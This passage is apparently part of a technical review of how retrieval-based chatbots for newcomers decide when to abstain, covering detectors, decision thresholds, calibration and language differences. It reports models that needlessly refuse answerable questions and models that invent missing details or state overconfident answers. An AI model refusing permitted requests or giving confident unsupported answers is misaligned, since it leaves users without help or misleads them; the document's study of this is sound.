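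The simplest measure is a line in the prompt that tells the model to abstain if the passages lack the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this on small models. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. For example, a page that gives the deadline for a different procedure is misleading because it contains a number of weeks, which is the kind of answer the user is asking for.

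### Scoring sentences and adding up

A separate detector can check the passages before the language model writes anything. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, trained a small classifier that reads the question with one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that the sentence contains part of the answer. Their best version takes the highest probability in each of three passages and averages the three:

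$$s = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k=1}^{3} \max_i \, p_{k,i}$$

Here $p_{k,i}$ is the probability that sentence $i$ in passage $k$ contains an answer. If $s$ is above 0.25, the system treats the question as answerable. One strong sentence is enough, since maxima of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 average 0.35. Three weak sentences can also be enough, since maxima of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.3, even though the classifier gives every sentence a probability below 0.5. Three passages that come close to answering the question but don't could easily produce such scores.

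Lajewska and Balog report an accuracy of 89.1% for the detector, compared with 83.9% when they had GPT-3.5 classify each passage and combined the results. But 4,035 of the 4,539 sets of passages in the test contain an answer, so a program that always replied "answerable" would score 88.9%. They report no precision or recall for the unanswerable sets, so the result does not show that the detector is useful. The test also covers only 38 different questions, which they combined with many selections of passages.

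The method is still useful in practice because it scores sentences, so the system can show the user the best ones or pass only those to the language model. But it counts a question as answerable if the passages cover any part of it. If a user asks where to appeal and what the deadline is, it would accept a page that explains only where to appeal.

### Reading the model's activations

When a language model reads a question and a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that reveals whether the passage contains the answer. Their method has four steps:

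1. They run the model on many answerable and unanswerable examples and record the activations just before it starts to reply.
2. They average the activations for each group and subtract the answerable average from the unanswerable one. The difference is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. They compute one for every layer and for several positions in the text.
3. They add each candidate direction to the activations while the model runs, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".
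4. For a new question with activations $h$, they measure how far $h$ points along the chosen direction, and flag the question if the score exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{score} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose each example is represented by two numbers instead of thousands, and the unanswerable examples average (3, 1) while the answerable ones average (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so the score is the first number. With a threshold of 2, a question at (2.6, 4) scores 2.6 and counts as unanswerable.

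Lavi and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. When the examples and the test came from the same set, the direction-based method detected 83.6% of the unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9% with Gemma. An ordinary classifier trained on the activations did slightly better, with 87.0% and 86.4%. But on sets not used in training, the classifier's recall dropped by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction-based method.

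This matters for a town, which is unlikely to have thousands of labelled questions of its own. It could take a direction from public data and set the threshold with a smaller number of local examples. Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold for each new dataset using 800 labelled examples, and their results were on average within 2.6% of those obtained with a direction from the same dataset. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which it has with an open model on its own servers, like the one in the Bern prototype, but usually not with a commercial model rented over the internet.

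The direction is useful for measuring, and the researchers also tried to use it to control the model. Adding enough of it made the model abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones.

They then reviewed 100 of the method's errors by hand. In 26 of them, the label in the test data appeared to be wrong, and the method may have been right. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. Three passages made sense only with the page title, which the model had not received. GOV.UK Chat sends the headings along with each passage, which should prevent this last kind of error.

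### Rating whether the passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate language model to judge whether the passages are sufficient, meaning that they allow a plausible answer to the question. This resembles explicit detection in OMoS-QA, but with a more careful definition. The model can judge sufficiency without being given the correct answer, so it can be used in a live service.

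The definition also covers ambiguous questions, for which the passages are sufficient only if they separate the possible readings and answer each one. For "How long do I have to appeal?", a page that gives the German deadlines of one and two weeks is sufficient if it explains which rejections each deadline applies to, but not if it only mentions both numbers. The rater cannot detect that a page is out of date, and neither can a guardrail that compares a draft with the passages.

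The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 difficult cases. In many of these cases, the passages mentioned the person or thing from the question but did not answer it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 87% and 96%. Without the worked example, accuracy fell to 87%. A smaller and cheaper model, FLAMe, reached 88%. It could read only a limited amount at once, so the researchers split the passages into pieces and counted the whole set as sufficient if any piece was. This method would fail when a rule is in one piece and its exception is in another.

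Using the rater, Joren and colleagues found that models often gave a wrong answer when the passages were insufficient and they should have abstained. Having any passages at all seemed to make the models more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages but on only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is welcome, because the passages answered many of the questions.

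The models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient, partly from memory and partly by guessing. The researchers therefore advise against abstaining every time the rater reports a gap. That advice suits a general assistant better than a chatbot for newcomers. An answer from memory has no source page for the user to check, and it may predate the latest change in the law. If a service may answer only from its source documents, such an answer is unsupported even when it is correct.

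### Asking the same question several times

Another family of methods asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of each reply. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. If 18 of 20 replies give two weeks, that answer is better supported than if the replies range from three days to three months.

Joren and colleagues used a more elaborate version. For each question they drew 20 answers from the model, then asked it five times whether the answer was correct, and used the share of positive judgements as a confidence score. They combined this score with the rater's verdict in a simple statistical model that predicts wrong answers, and the system abstained when the predicted risk of a wrong answer was high enough. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they instead asked the model once for its two most likely answers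 and a probability for each.

They measured the benefit as the share of correct answers among the questions that the system still answered. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the rater's verdict improved this share by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on one set of questions, at the strictest settings. On another set, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the verdict made no difference. These figures do not measure how many unanswerable questions the method would catch, so they cannot be compared with the counts from OMoS-QA.

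Asking the same question repeatedly tests whether the model is consistent, but a model can be consistently wrong. If most of its training data dates from before the German reform of June 2026, it may give the old meaning of *Asylantragstellung* in all 20 replies. It may also repeat an error if the search keeps returning the same misleading page. Repetition is therefore better at exposing guesses than at showing that a source document supports the answer, which still requires comparing the answer with the passages.

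## Deciding when to answer: wrong answers against needless refusals

A detector produces a score, such as the probability that the passages contain an answer. Someone has to choose the threshold below which the service declines to answer. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but causes more needless refusals.

### Error rate and answer rate

Suppose a service drafts answers to 100 questions and gives each draft a confidence score, which is an estimate of the probability that it is right. The figures here are invented:

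| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 1 | 4% |

Plotting the error rate against the answer rate gives a curve. Changing the threshold moves the service along this curve, while a better model or a better confidence score lowers the curve.

A system's answer rate and error rate at a single point on the curve are weak evidence of how well it chooses which questions to answer. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so they compare error rates at the same answer rate. For the same reason, GOV.UK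 Chat's answer rate of 88% is hard to judge without the matching error rate.

### A rule for choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each outcome means for the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the drafted answer is right, $b$ the benefit of a right answer, $c$ the cost of a wrong one and $r$ the cost of a refusal. Showing the answer is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, and refusing is worth $-r$. The service should answer when

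$$pb - (1-p)c > -r$$

Collecting the terms with $p$ gives $p(b + c) > c - r$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{c - r}{b + c}$$

The values below are illustrative, and an operator would have to choose its own:

| Situation | $b$ | $c$ | $r$ | Answer if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helpline can take the question the same day | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| The user has nowhere else to ask | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.55 |
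| Nowhere else to ask, and a mistake could mean a missed appeal | 1 | 40 | 4 | 0.88 |

A draft with a 70% chance of being right should reach the user only in the middle row.

Urgency makes both errors worse, so it does not always call for more caution. When $c$ and $r$ are both large compared with $b$, the threshold is close to $1 - r/c$, and only their ratio matters. The threshold is about 0.9 if a refusal is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, and about 0.5 if it is half as bad. A working referral lowers $r$. In the last row of the table, a helpline that reduced $r$ from 4 to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.96, because the service could then refer almost every doubtful case with little harm.

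Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simpler version in which a refusal scores zero. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. They note that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, which varies with the application and the users. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which concerns models that can stop partway through their reasoning, interprets the threshold as the value of what happens after the model gives up. For a newcomer, what happens next could be a call to a helpline, or they could get no help.

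A single threshold for a whole service is crude because some wrong answers do more harm than others. A wrong opening time wastes someone's bus trip. With $c = 2$ and $r = 0.5$ for such questions, the service should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. An operator could set thresholds by topic, with stricter ones for deadlines and residence status.

The probability $p$ also depends on whether the passages contain the answer and whether the model has stated it correctly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that judging each of these requires a different signal, so a single confidence threshold does not handle both. A service can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. If there is a 0.90 probability that the passages contain the answer, and a 0.95 probability that the model states it correctly when they do,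 $p$ is 0.855, just below the threshold in the first row of the table.

### The arguments for caution and for answering

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend whose legal knowledge comes from television should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer who answers outside their field may be breaking professional rules.

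A public chatbot has read the relevant page, like the friend who has been to court, but its answers also carry the authority of an office, like the lawyer's. That authority is a reason for caution, because a newcomer who gets a clear answer from the town has little reason to keep looking. Scale is another reason, because a counsellor who misremembers a deadline misinforms the people who come in that week, whereas a chatbot may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it.

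Refusing a question can make the user more likely to get a wrong answer. They may turn to a cousin, a Facebook group or a general-purpose chatbot, and the refusal does harm if those sources are wrong more often than the service would have been. Refusals are also harder for the operator to notice than wrong answers, which can lead to a complaint or a newspaper story. A person who gives up after a refusal and misses a benefit probably tells no one. An operator that reacts only to complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold for answering too high.

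Much of this disagreement is about the size of $r$, which differs between towns. Strictness is easier to defend where a counsellor answers within a day than where the wait is three weeks. The rule doesn't specify who should choose the values, and a town's legal department may weigh a wrong answer differently from the person asking.

### The effect of the question mix

The share of unanswerable questions affects how many replies lack a source, as well as how many of a detector's flags are wrong. Take a detector that catches 84% of unanswerable questions and wrongly refuses 16% of the rest, roughly like Llama-3-70B in German on OMoS-QA when asked directly. For every 1,000 questions:

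| Share of unanswerable questions | Replies | Replies without a source | Refusals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 772 | 16 (2%) | 228 | 144 (63%) |
| 22% | 690 | 35 (5%) | 310 | 125 (40%) |
| 50% | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

If 22% of questions are unanswerable, as in OMoS-QA's German test, about one reply in twenty has no supporting source. The share rises to about one in six if half of the questions are unanswerable.

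The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can therefore change what the service should do. When half of the questions are unanswerable, a question that passes the detector has only an 84% chance of having an answer in the documents. That is below the 0.86 threshold for a service with a good helpline, so passing the detector is not enough to justify a reply. When only 10% are unanswerable, 63% of the questions that the detector flags do have an answer. If refusals do serious harm and the threshold is 0.55, the service would do better to try answering even the flagged questions, provided that the model usually answers correctly when the documents contain the answer.

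An operator rarely controls the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A reform can prompt many questions about rules that the pages don't yet cover, which raises the share of replies without a source even though the software hasn't changed.

### How readily models abstain

Developers have had little reason to train language models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine a guess can only help a model's score.

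*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary details, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A response counted as abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or answered only part of the question. Across 20 models, performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size had almost no effect on performance.

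Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, with correct abstentions falling from 46.6% to 45.4%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one changed the model's training and the other changed only how long the model reasoned.

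The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Some current models are far less likely to guess, at least on questions they answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge, subtracting wrong answers from right ones with no penalty for declining. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right.

Other leading models still tend to answer rather than refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% wrongly and left only about 10% unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and 36% unanswered. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, Carbon is the better choice at either value of $r$ in the table of thresholds, and Fable becomes better only when the penalty for a refusal is above about 6. These figures come from tests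 without source documents, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison with its own pages.

Knowing when not to act appears to be harder still. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one to carry out and one to leave alone. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. This would matter if a chatbot went beyond answering questions and submitted forms for people.

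### Telling a model what mistakes cost

An operator could state in the prompt how to weigh wrong answers against refusals and let the model decide when to answer. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with six older models and multiple-choice questions. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6–42% of the time. They also refused some questions when even a random guess would have gained points on average. In a plain gambling task with the same payoffs, they refused 93–99% of the losing bets. The models could do the arithmetic on its own, but not when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

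Newer models had the same problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, but ten models hardly changed how often they declined to answer. Telling them to base that decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

Separating the steps works better when wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. Wu and colleagues had the model answer, state its confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer, each in a separate call. On the hardest test, with an eight-point penalty for a wrong answer, this raised the average score from −3.66 to −1.31, still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. When the penalty was small, separating the steps slightly lowered the scores. A service can also use ordinary software to compare the confidence with the threshold, since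 that step does not need a language model.

The simplest prompt permits the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but its effect is hard to predict. On questions about obscure facts, Zong and colleagues found that this instruction reduced the answer rate to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. They then made each model give its best guess after every abstention. These guesses showed that GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also more than half of its right ones.

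The paper's prompt asks for a confidence score, lists some principles of honesty and states a payoff for each outcome, including a small reward for abstaining. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers, but 36% of the answers it showed were wrong. The reward for abstaining influenced the model much more than the penalty for errors. An operator can use the paper's forced-guess test to check whether a chatbot's refusals are preventing mistakes or mostly withholding good answers.

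### A strict prompt in practice: MTRACE

Bakkali and Mudet (2026), in *MTRACE*, tested a strict prompt in a complete RAG system that searches French and English Wikipedia passages. The prompt tells a small model, Mistral-7B, to use only the retrieved extracts, make no assumptions and reply with a fixed refusal if information is missing. They wrote 50 questions to test the system. It refused all 10 unanswerable ones, but also 18 of the 40 they considered answerable.

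The perfect score on unanswerable questions is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 10 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. At least one question was absurd, asking how the Romans' interstellar voyages influenced Egyptian temples, whereas newcomers will mostly ask about real things. The needless refusals are more informative. Bakkali and Mudet attribute them largely to broad questions, such as one about the main consequences of the First World War in Europe, for which no short passage contained the whole answer. Newcomers' questions can be similarly broad, such as "What do I have to do after I arrive?"

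Whether the strict prompt is worthwhile depends on $r$. Suppose that $c = 10$ and that, without the strict prompt, the system would have answered the 18 answerable questions correctly and the 10 unanswerable ones wrongly. Each justified refusal then saves $c - r$, and each needless one loses $b + r$. If users can turn to a good helpline ($r = 0.5$), the refusals save 95 and lose 27. If users have nowhere else to ask ($r = 4$), the refusals save 60 and lose 90, so the less careful system would have served them better.

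### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (*When Silence Is Golden*, 2026) did this for questions whose answers change over time, such as who was married to someone in a given year. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses, improved detection of unanswerable questions by 20% compared with training on worked examples alone. But the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and abstention, and struggled to choose the right share of unanswerable questions for training.

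Training a model to abstain fixes its answer rate, which is a drawback for a public service. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points. They recommend training the model only to answer well and using a separate confidence score with an adjustable threshold to decide when to abstain. At the same answer rates, this gave average error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods of abstention training. They did not test it with retrieval, so the size of the gain may differ in a RAG service, but the threshold would still be adjustable. A town could, for example, raise it for asylum questions in the week of a reform without retraining the model.

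### Calibration

The rule works only if a score of 0.86 means an 86% chance of being right. A score with this property is calibrated. To check it, an operator sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \, \left| \text{confidence}_k - \text{accuracy}_k \right|$$

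Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$, and $N$ is the total. If 100 answers have 90% confidence and 70 are right, and another 100 have 60% confidence and 50 are right, the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15.

Wang and colleagues found far larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had an ECE of 0.50. When the researchers, rather than the models, applied the correct threshold for the stated penalty, all ten models scored better. Every score still stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question, because the confidence scores were too high. Everyday questions about housing or school enrolment would probably produce smaller gaps than an exam designed to be hard for the models.

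An overconfident score can still be useful if it ranks good answers above bad ones. Suppose a town wants its chatbot to answer only when the answer is at least 86% likely to be right. If the town checks 500 past answers by hand and finds that those with scores around 0.95 are right 86% of the time, it can set the threshold at 0.95.

### Why a tuned threshold can fail in use

A threshold chosen this way is reliable only while new questions resemble the ones the town checked. Real users' questions are messier than most test questions, the share of unanswerable questions can change, and a threshold that works for German may be wrong for Dari.

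Software updates are another cause. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to answer more accurately often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. A separate classifier that reads the model's activations stayed fairly stable, but the researchers had refitted it to the new version. An operator that rents a model may get an update without asking for one, and should then recheck the threshold.

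A sample can also understate the error rate by chance. If a town checks 100 answers above its threshold and finds two mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Trying 20 thresholds and keeping the one with the best result makes the estimate even more optimistic. Zong and colleagues describe statistical procedures that account for this and choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same population as the checked ones, and a change in the law can suddenly make that assumption false.

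## Differences between languages

When a page lacks the answer to a question, a model can detect this in one language but fail to detect it in another. One person may then get a correct refusal while a neighbour who asks the same question gets an unsupported answer. An operator that tests only in the official language will not find this problem.

### German, English and Arabic

Kleinle and colleagues translated the OMoS-QA questions and documents into Arabic with DeepL, then tested Llama-3-70B on all nine pairings of question and document language across German, English and Arabic. As before, an empty list of answer sentences counted as "unanswerable". The table shows counts calculated from their percentages. The first number in each cell is how many of the 55 unanswerable questions the model correctly flagged, and the second is how many of the 197 answerable ones it wrongly flagged.

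| Documents | German questions | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37 / 16 | 39 / 16 | 41 / 24 |
| English | 36 / 13 | 35 / 12 | 37 / 13 |
| Arabic | 40 / 15 | 37 / 13 | 30 / 12 |

Recall on unanswerable questions ranges from 54.5% (30 of 55) for Arabic questions on Arabic documents to 74.5% (41 of 55) for Arabic questions on German documents. The high figure mostly reflects a tendency to flag more questions as unanswerable, rather than better results for Arabic speakers. Compared with German questions on the same German documents, the model correctly flagged four more unanswerable questions but wrongly flagged eight more answerable ones, and F1 is practically the same (0.683 and 0.685). The model also found less of the answer when there was one, with a sentence recall of 41.8% instead of 46.6%.

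With Arabic questions on Arabic documents, the model wrongly flagged only 12 answerable questions as unanswerable, but it missed so many unanswerable ones that F1 fell to 0.62, the lowest of the nine results. On these numbers, a service that gave the model Arabic translations of its pages would have missed 25 of the 55 unanswerable questions, compared with 14 if it had left the pages in German.

Fifty-five questions are too few to settle most of these comparisons. German and English differ by two questions (37 and 35), which could easily be chance, especially as the team ran the model with some randomness in its replies. The 11-question gap between the highest and lowest results is less likely to be chance. Taken separately, the true recall could plausibly be 42% to 67% for the lowest result and 62% to 84% for the highest. The comparison is more precise than those ranges suggest because both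 results come from the same 55 questions, but picking the extremes of nine results exaggerates the difference. A test with separate questions for each language would need roughly 370 unanswerable questions per language to have a good chance of telling a recall of 67% from one of 57%.

The translation is a bigger problem than the sample size. No Arabic speaker wrote any of the questions, and DeepL's standard Arabic is probably easier to process than what people type on a phone. DeepL also translated the documents one sentence at a time, to keep the sentence numbers aligned, which could separate a pronoun from the noun it referred to. The poor result on Arabic documents may therefore reflect the quality of the translated pages as much as Llama's Arabic. The German–English comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because 185 of the 252 test questions were originally in German and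 the other 67 in English.

The test shows that this model could handle a question and a document in different languages, and it gives a reason to doubt that translating the documents makes a service safer. The model's weakness in Arabic does not extend to every language with a non-Latin alphabet. When both the question and the document were in Ukrainian, it caught 35 unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 12 answerable ones, the same as in English.

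### Too many answers in one language, too many refusals in another

Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, avoided machine translation by hiring 31 native speakers of 18 languages. An annotator read the start of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question. A search then returned up to ten passages from the Wikipedia in that language, and annotators judged whether each one was relevant to the question. The resulting dataset, NoMIRACL, comes with two measures:

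$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions that the model treats as answerable}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{answerable questions to which the model replies "I don't know"}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

The hallucination rate is 100% minus the recall on unanswerable questions, and the error rate is the share of answerable questions that a service would refuse. "Hallucination" is a strong word, since the model only had to indicate whether an answer was present, not write one.

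The models are now history. GPT-4 struck the best balance, and even it treated 35.5% of the unanswerable questions as answerable. The differences between languages within a single model are still instructive. These are the results for Mistral-7B in the languages that ALMA offers (ALMA may well use a different model):

| Language | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% |
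| Persian (Farsi) | 52.4% | 22.4% |
| Spanish | 17.2% | 28.0% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% |

In Persian the model did worse than in English on both measures. In Swahili it refused to answer far more often. If 22% of questions were unanswerable, as in OMoS-QA's German test, the service would needlessly refuse 62 of every 1,000 English questions and answer 94 without a source, compared with 449 and 33 in Swahili. An operator that looked only at unsupported answers would miss the needless refusals and conclude that Swahili was its safest language.

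Some of these differences come from the material, because each language has its own questions and its own Wikipedia. Thakur and colleagues suggest that searches of a small Wikipedia return less relevant passages, which are easier to reject. That could explain the low hallucination rate in Swahili, but not why the model failed to identify the answer in more than half of the answerable cases.

Changing the prompt affected languages differently too. Asking Mistral-7B to explain its reasoning first lowered its average hallucination rate from 40.0% to 30.3% but raised its error rate from 25.5% to 33.8%. In Swahili, the same instruction raised the hallucination rate to 22.8% and lowered the error rate to 50.4%. Extra training had even less predictable effects. After training on examples in all 18 languages, Llama-3-8B replied to every Arabic question that the answer was present, while in Bengali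 it often answered "I don't know".

Newer models still show some of this. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave six models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, in which essential information is missing or contradicted. The problems come from ReliableMath, an English test that the researchers translated into French and Greek with a language model. With an ordinary prompt, most models rarely objected to the unsolvable versions. When a second prompt allowed them to say that a problem had no solution, every model abstained far more often.

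For Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3 models, the second prompt produced similar rates of correct abstention in all three languages, but needless abstentions were more common in French and Greek than in English. Two other models were versions of Llama adapted to French or Greek. Correct and needless abstentions both rose in the language each model was adapted to, which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues interpret as a lower threshold for abstaining in that language. A town that picks a model adapted to Arabic might see the same pattern and mistake it for better detection of unanswerable questions.

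The study's results are also somewhat encouraging for detectors that read a model's activations. A single classifier trained on all the languages matched or beat separate classifiers for each language, so a town could pool its labelled examples instead of collecting a full set in every language. It would still need to check the threshold in each language, because the signal was significantly weaker in Greek than in English for four of the five models tested in both. The study used mathematics problems with a missing number, which are only a rough stand-in for pages with a missing deadline.

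### Reading documents in another language

*Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions* (Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth, 2025) presents two datasets that help to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the document's language. In both, either the question or the document is in English. miXQuAD covers 12 languages, each with 1,190 answerable questions and up to 882 unanswerable ones that people wrote to look answerable. MLQA-IDK covers seven languages, and its unanswerable questions come from swapping a name or replacing a word with its opposite.

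On miXQuAD, the models did better with English documents and questions in another language than the other way round. For Hindi, the average F1 was 51.8 with English documents and 29.0 with English questions. For Thai, the scores were 47.6 and 31.9, while German and Spanish showed hardly any difference. Questions are short and usually simple, so a model can answer them with a weaker grasp of their language. The researchers add that copying an answer out of an English text is easier for models that learned the task in English.

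The models have at most 13 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test also leaves out questions that translated badly, which a live service has to handle. Gorodissky and colleagues translated each question back into English and dropped it if the result strayed too far from the original. This removed about a third of the unanswerable questions in Thai.

Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that a question might have no answer affected scores more than any of these language differences. With English documents and questions in other languages, it raised GPT-4o mini's F1 on unanswerable questions from 5 to 58, and its score on answerable questions also rose. Asking only whether the text held an answer (explicit detection) again involved a trade-off compared with inferred detection. It raised the multilingual model AYA-101's recall on unanswerable questions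 from 60% to 85% but lowered its recall on answerable ones from 93% to 71%.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, used only answerable questions and compared two situations that matter to a town: a question in the user's language with a document in English, and a question and document both in the user's language. GPT-4o had an F1 of 83 with everything in English, 79 when only the question was in another language and 76 when the document was too. DeepSeek-V3 and most of the small instruction-trained models followed the same order. The larger instruction-trained versions of Llama and Qwen did slightly better when the two languages matched, but keeping the original document lowered no model's score by much.

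*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on how a document's language affects a model's answers. It tested five models on the same articles in 18 languages, including Amharic, Nepali, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The questions and answers stayed in English, so only the language of the article varied. Each answer was scored by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the score was 0.456 for English articles and on average 0.078 lower for articles in the other languages, a drop of about 17%. For questions written by people, the drop was about twice as large (0.152).

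Scores fell by 0.061 for Portuguese, even though it has plenty of text online. The average drop for the 16 other languages was only 0.016 larger, and the drop for Swahili was smaller than for Portuguese. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its exact words, many of which are probably in the reference answer, but one that reads the Portuguese version has to find its own English words and loses points even for a good paraphrase. This would also fit the finding that the gaps were largest for questions about literal facts and questions that require combining facts, rather than for questions about an author's purpose.

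But part of the loss is real. Human raters who compared two answers to the same question preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear judgements. Giving the models only the relevant paragraphs instead of the whole article did not shrink the gap, so a RAG system that supplies short passages probably won't avoid it. The articles come from the library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose style is far from that of a benefits page. Da Silva and Eicher also left unanswerable questions out of the scores, so their study measures how well models read, not whether they notice that the text lacks an answer.

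### Correct answers with parts missing

When a chatbot is weaker in a user's language, the most common effect may be an incomplete answer. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that works against extremism. In June 2026 they put the same 150 questions about voting in ten American states to six general-purpose models, in English and in Spanish, with web search on. Like the rules newcomers deal with, voting rules differ from place to place, change often and have deadlines and exceptions.

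In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Omissions accounted for about two thirds of the difference. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones and usually had the main point right, but they left out a deadline, an exception or one of the accepted documents. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). Literal translation caused further confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

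A good result in English did not guarantee one in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, second best in English at 84%, lost more than 20 percentage points. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The overall gap between the two languages is too large to be explained that way. It appeared in recent models and in one of the world's best-resourced languages, so it is probably wider for Dari or Tigrinya.

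The cause is less certain. According to ISD, De la Fuente told a Spanish-language news outlet that a shortage of Spanish sources may be one reason, yet the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. Only a third of the answers that cited nothing were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish, probably because the model had not searched. A service that always searches its own pages avoids this problem, but it can still leave out an exception when it answers in Spanish from an English page.

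In an older Canadian experiment, reported in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024) asked ChatGPT in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get in Canada. Of the 11 vaccines in the national standard, the English answer named 91%, the Arabic one 45%, the Hindi one 27% and the Somali one none. The Somali answer gave general information about social services and advised the user to contact vaccination agencies. The Igbo answer was about children's books and birth control. Tamil and Gujarati also scored zero, and all four languages did so again when the researchers repeated the question.

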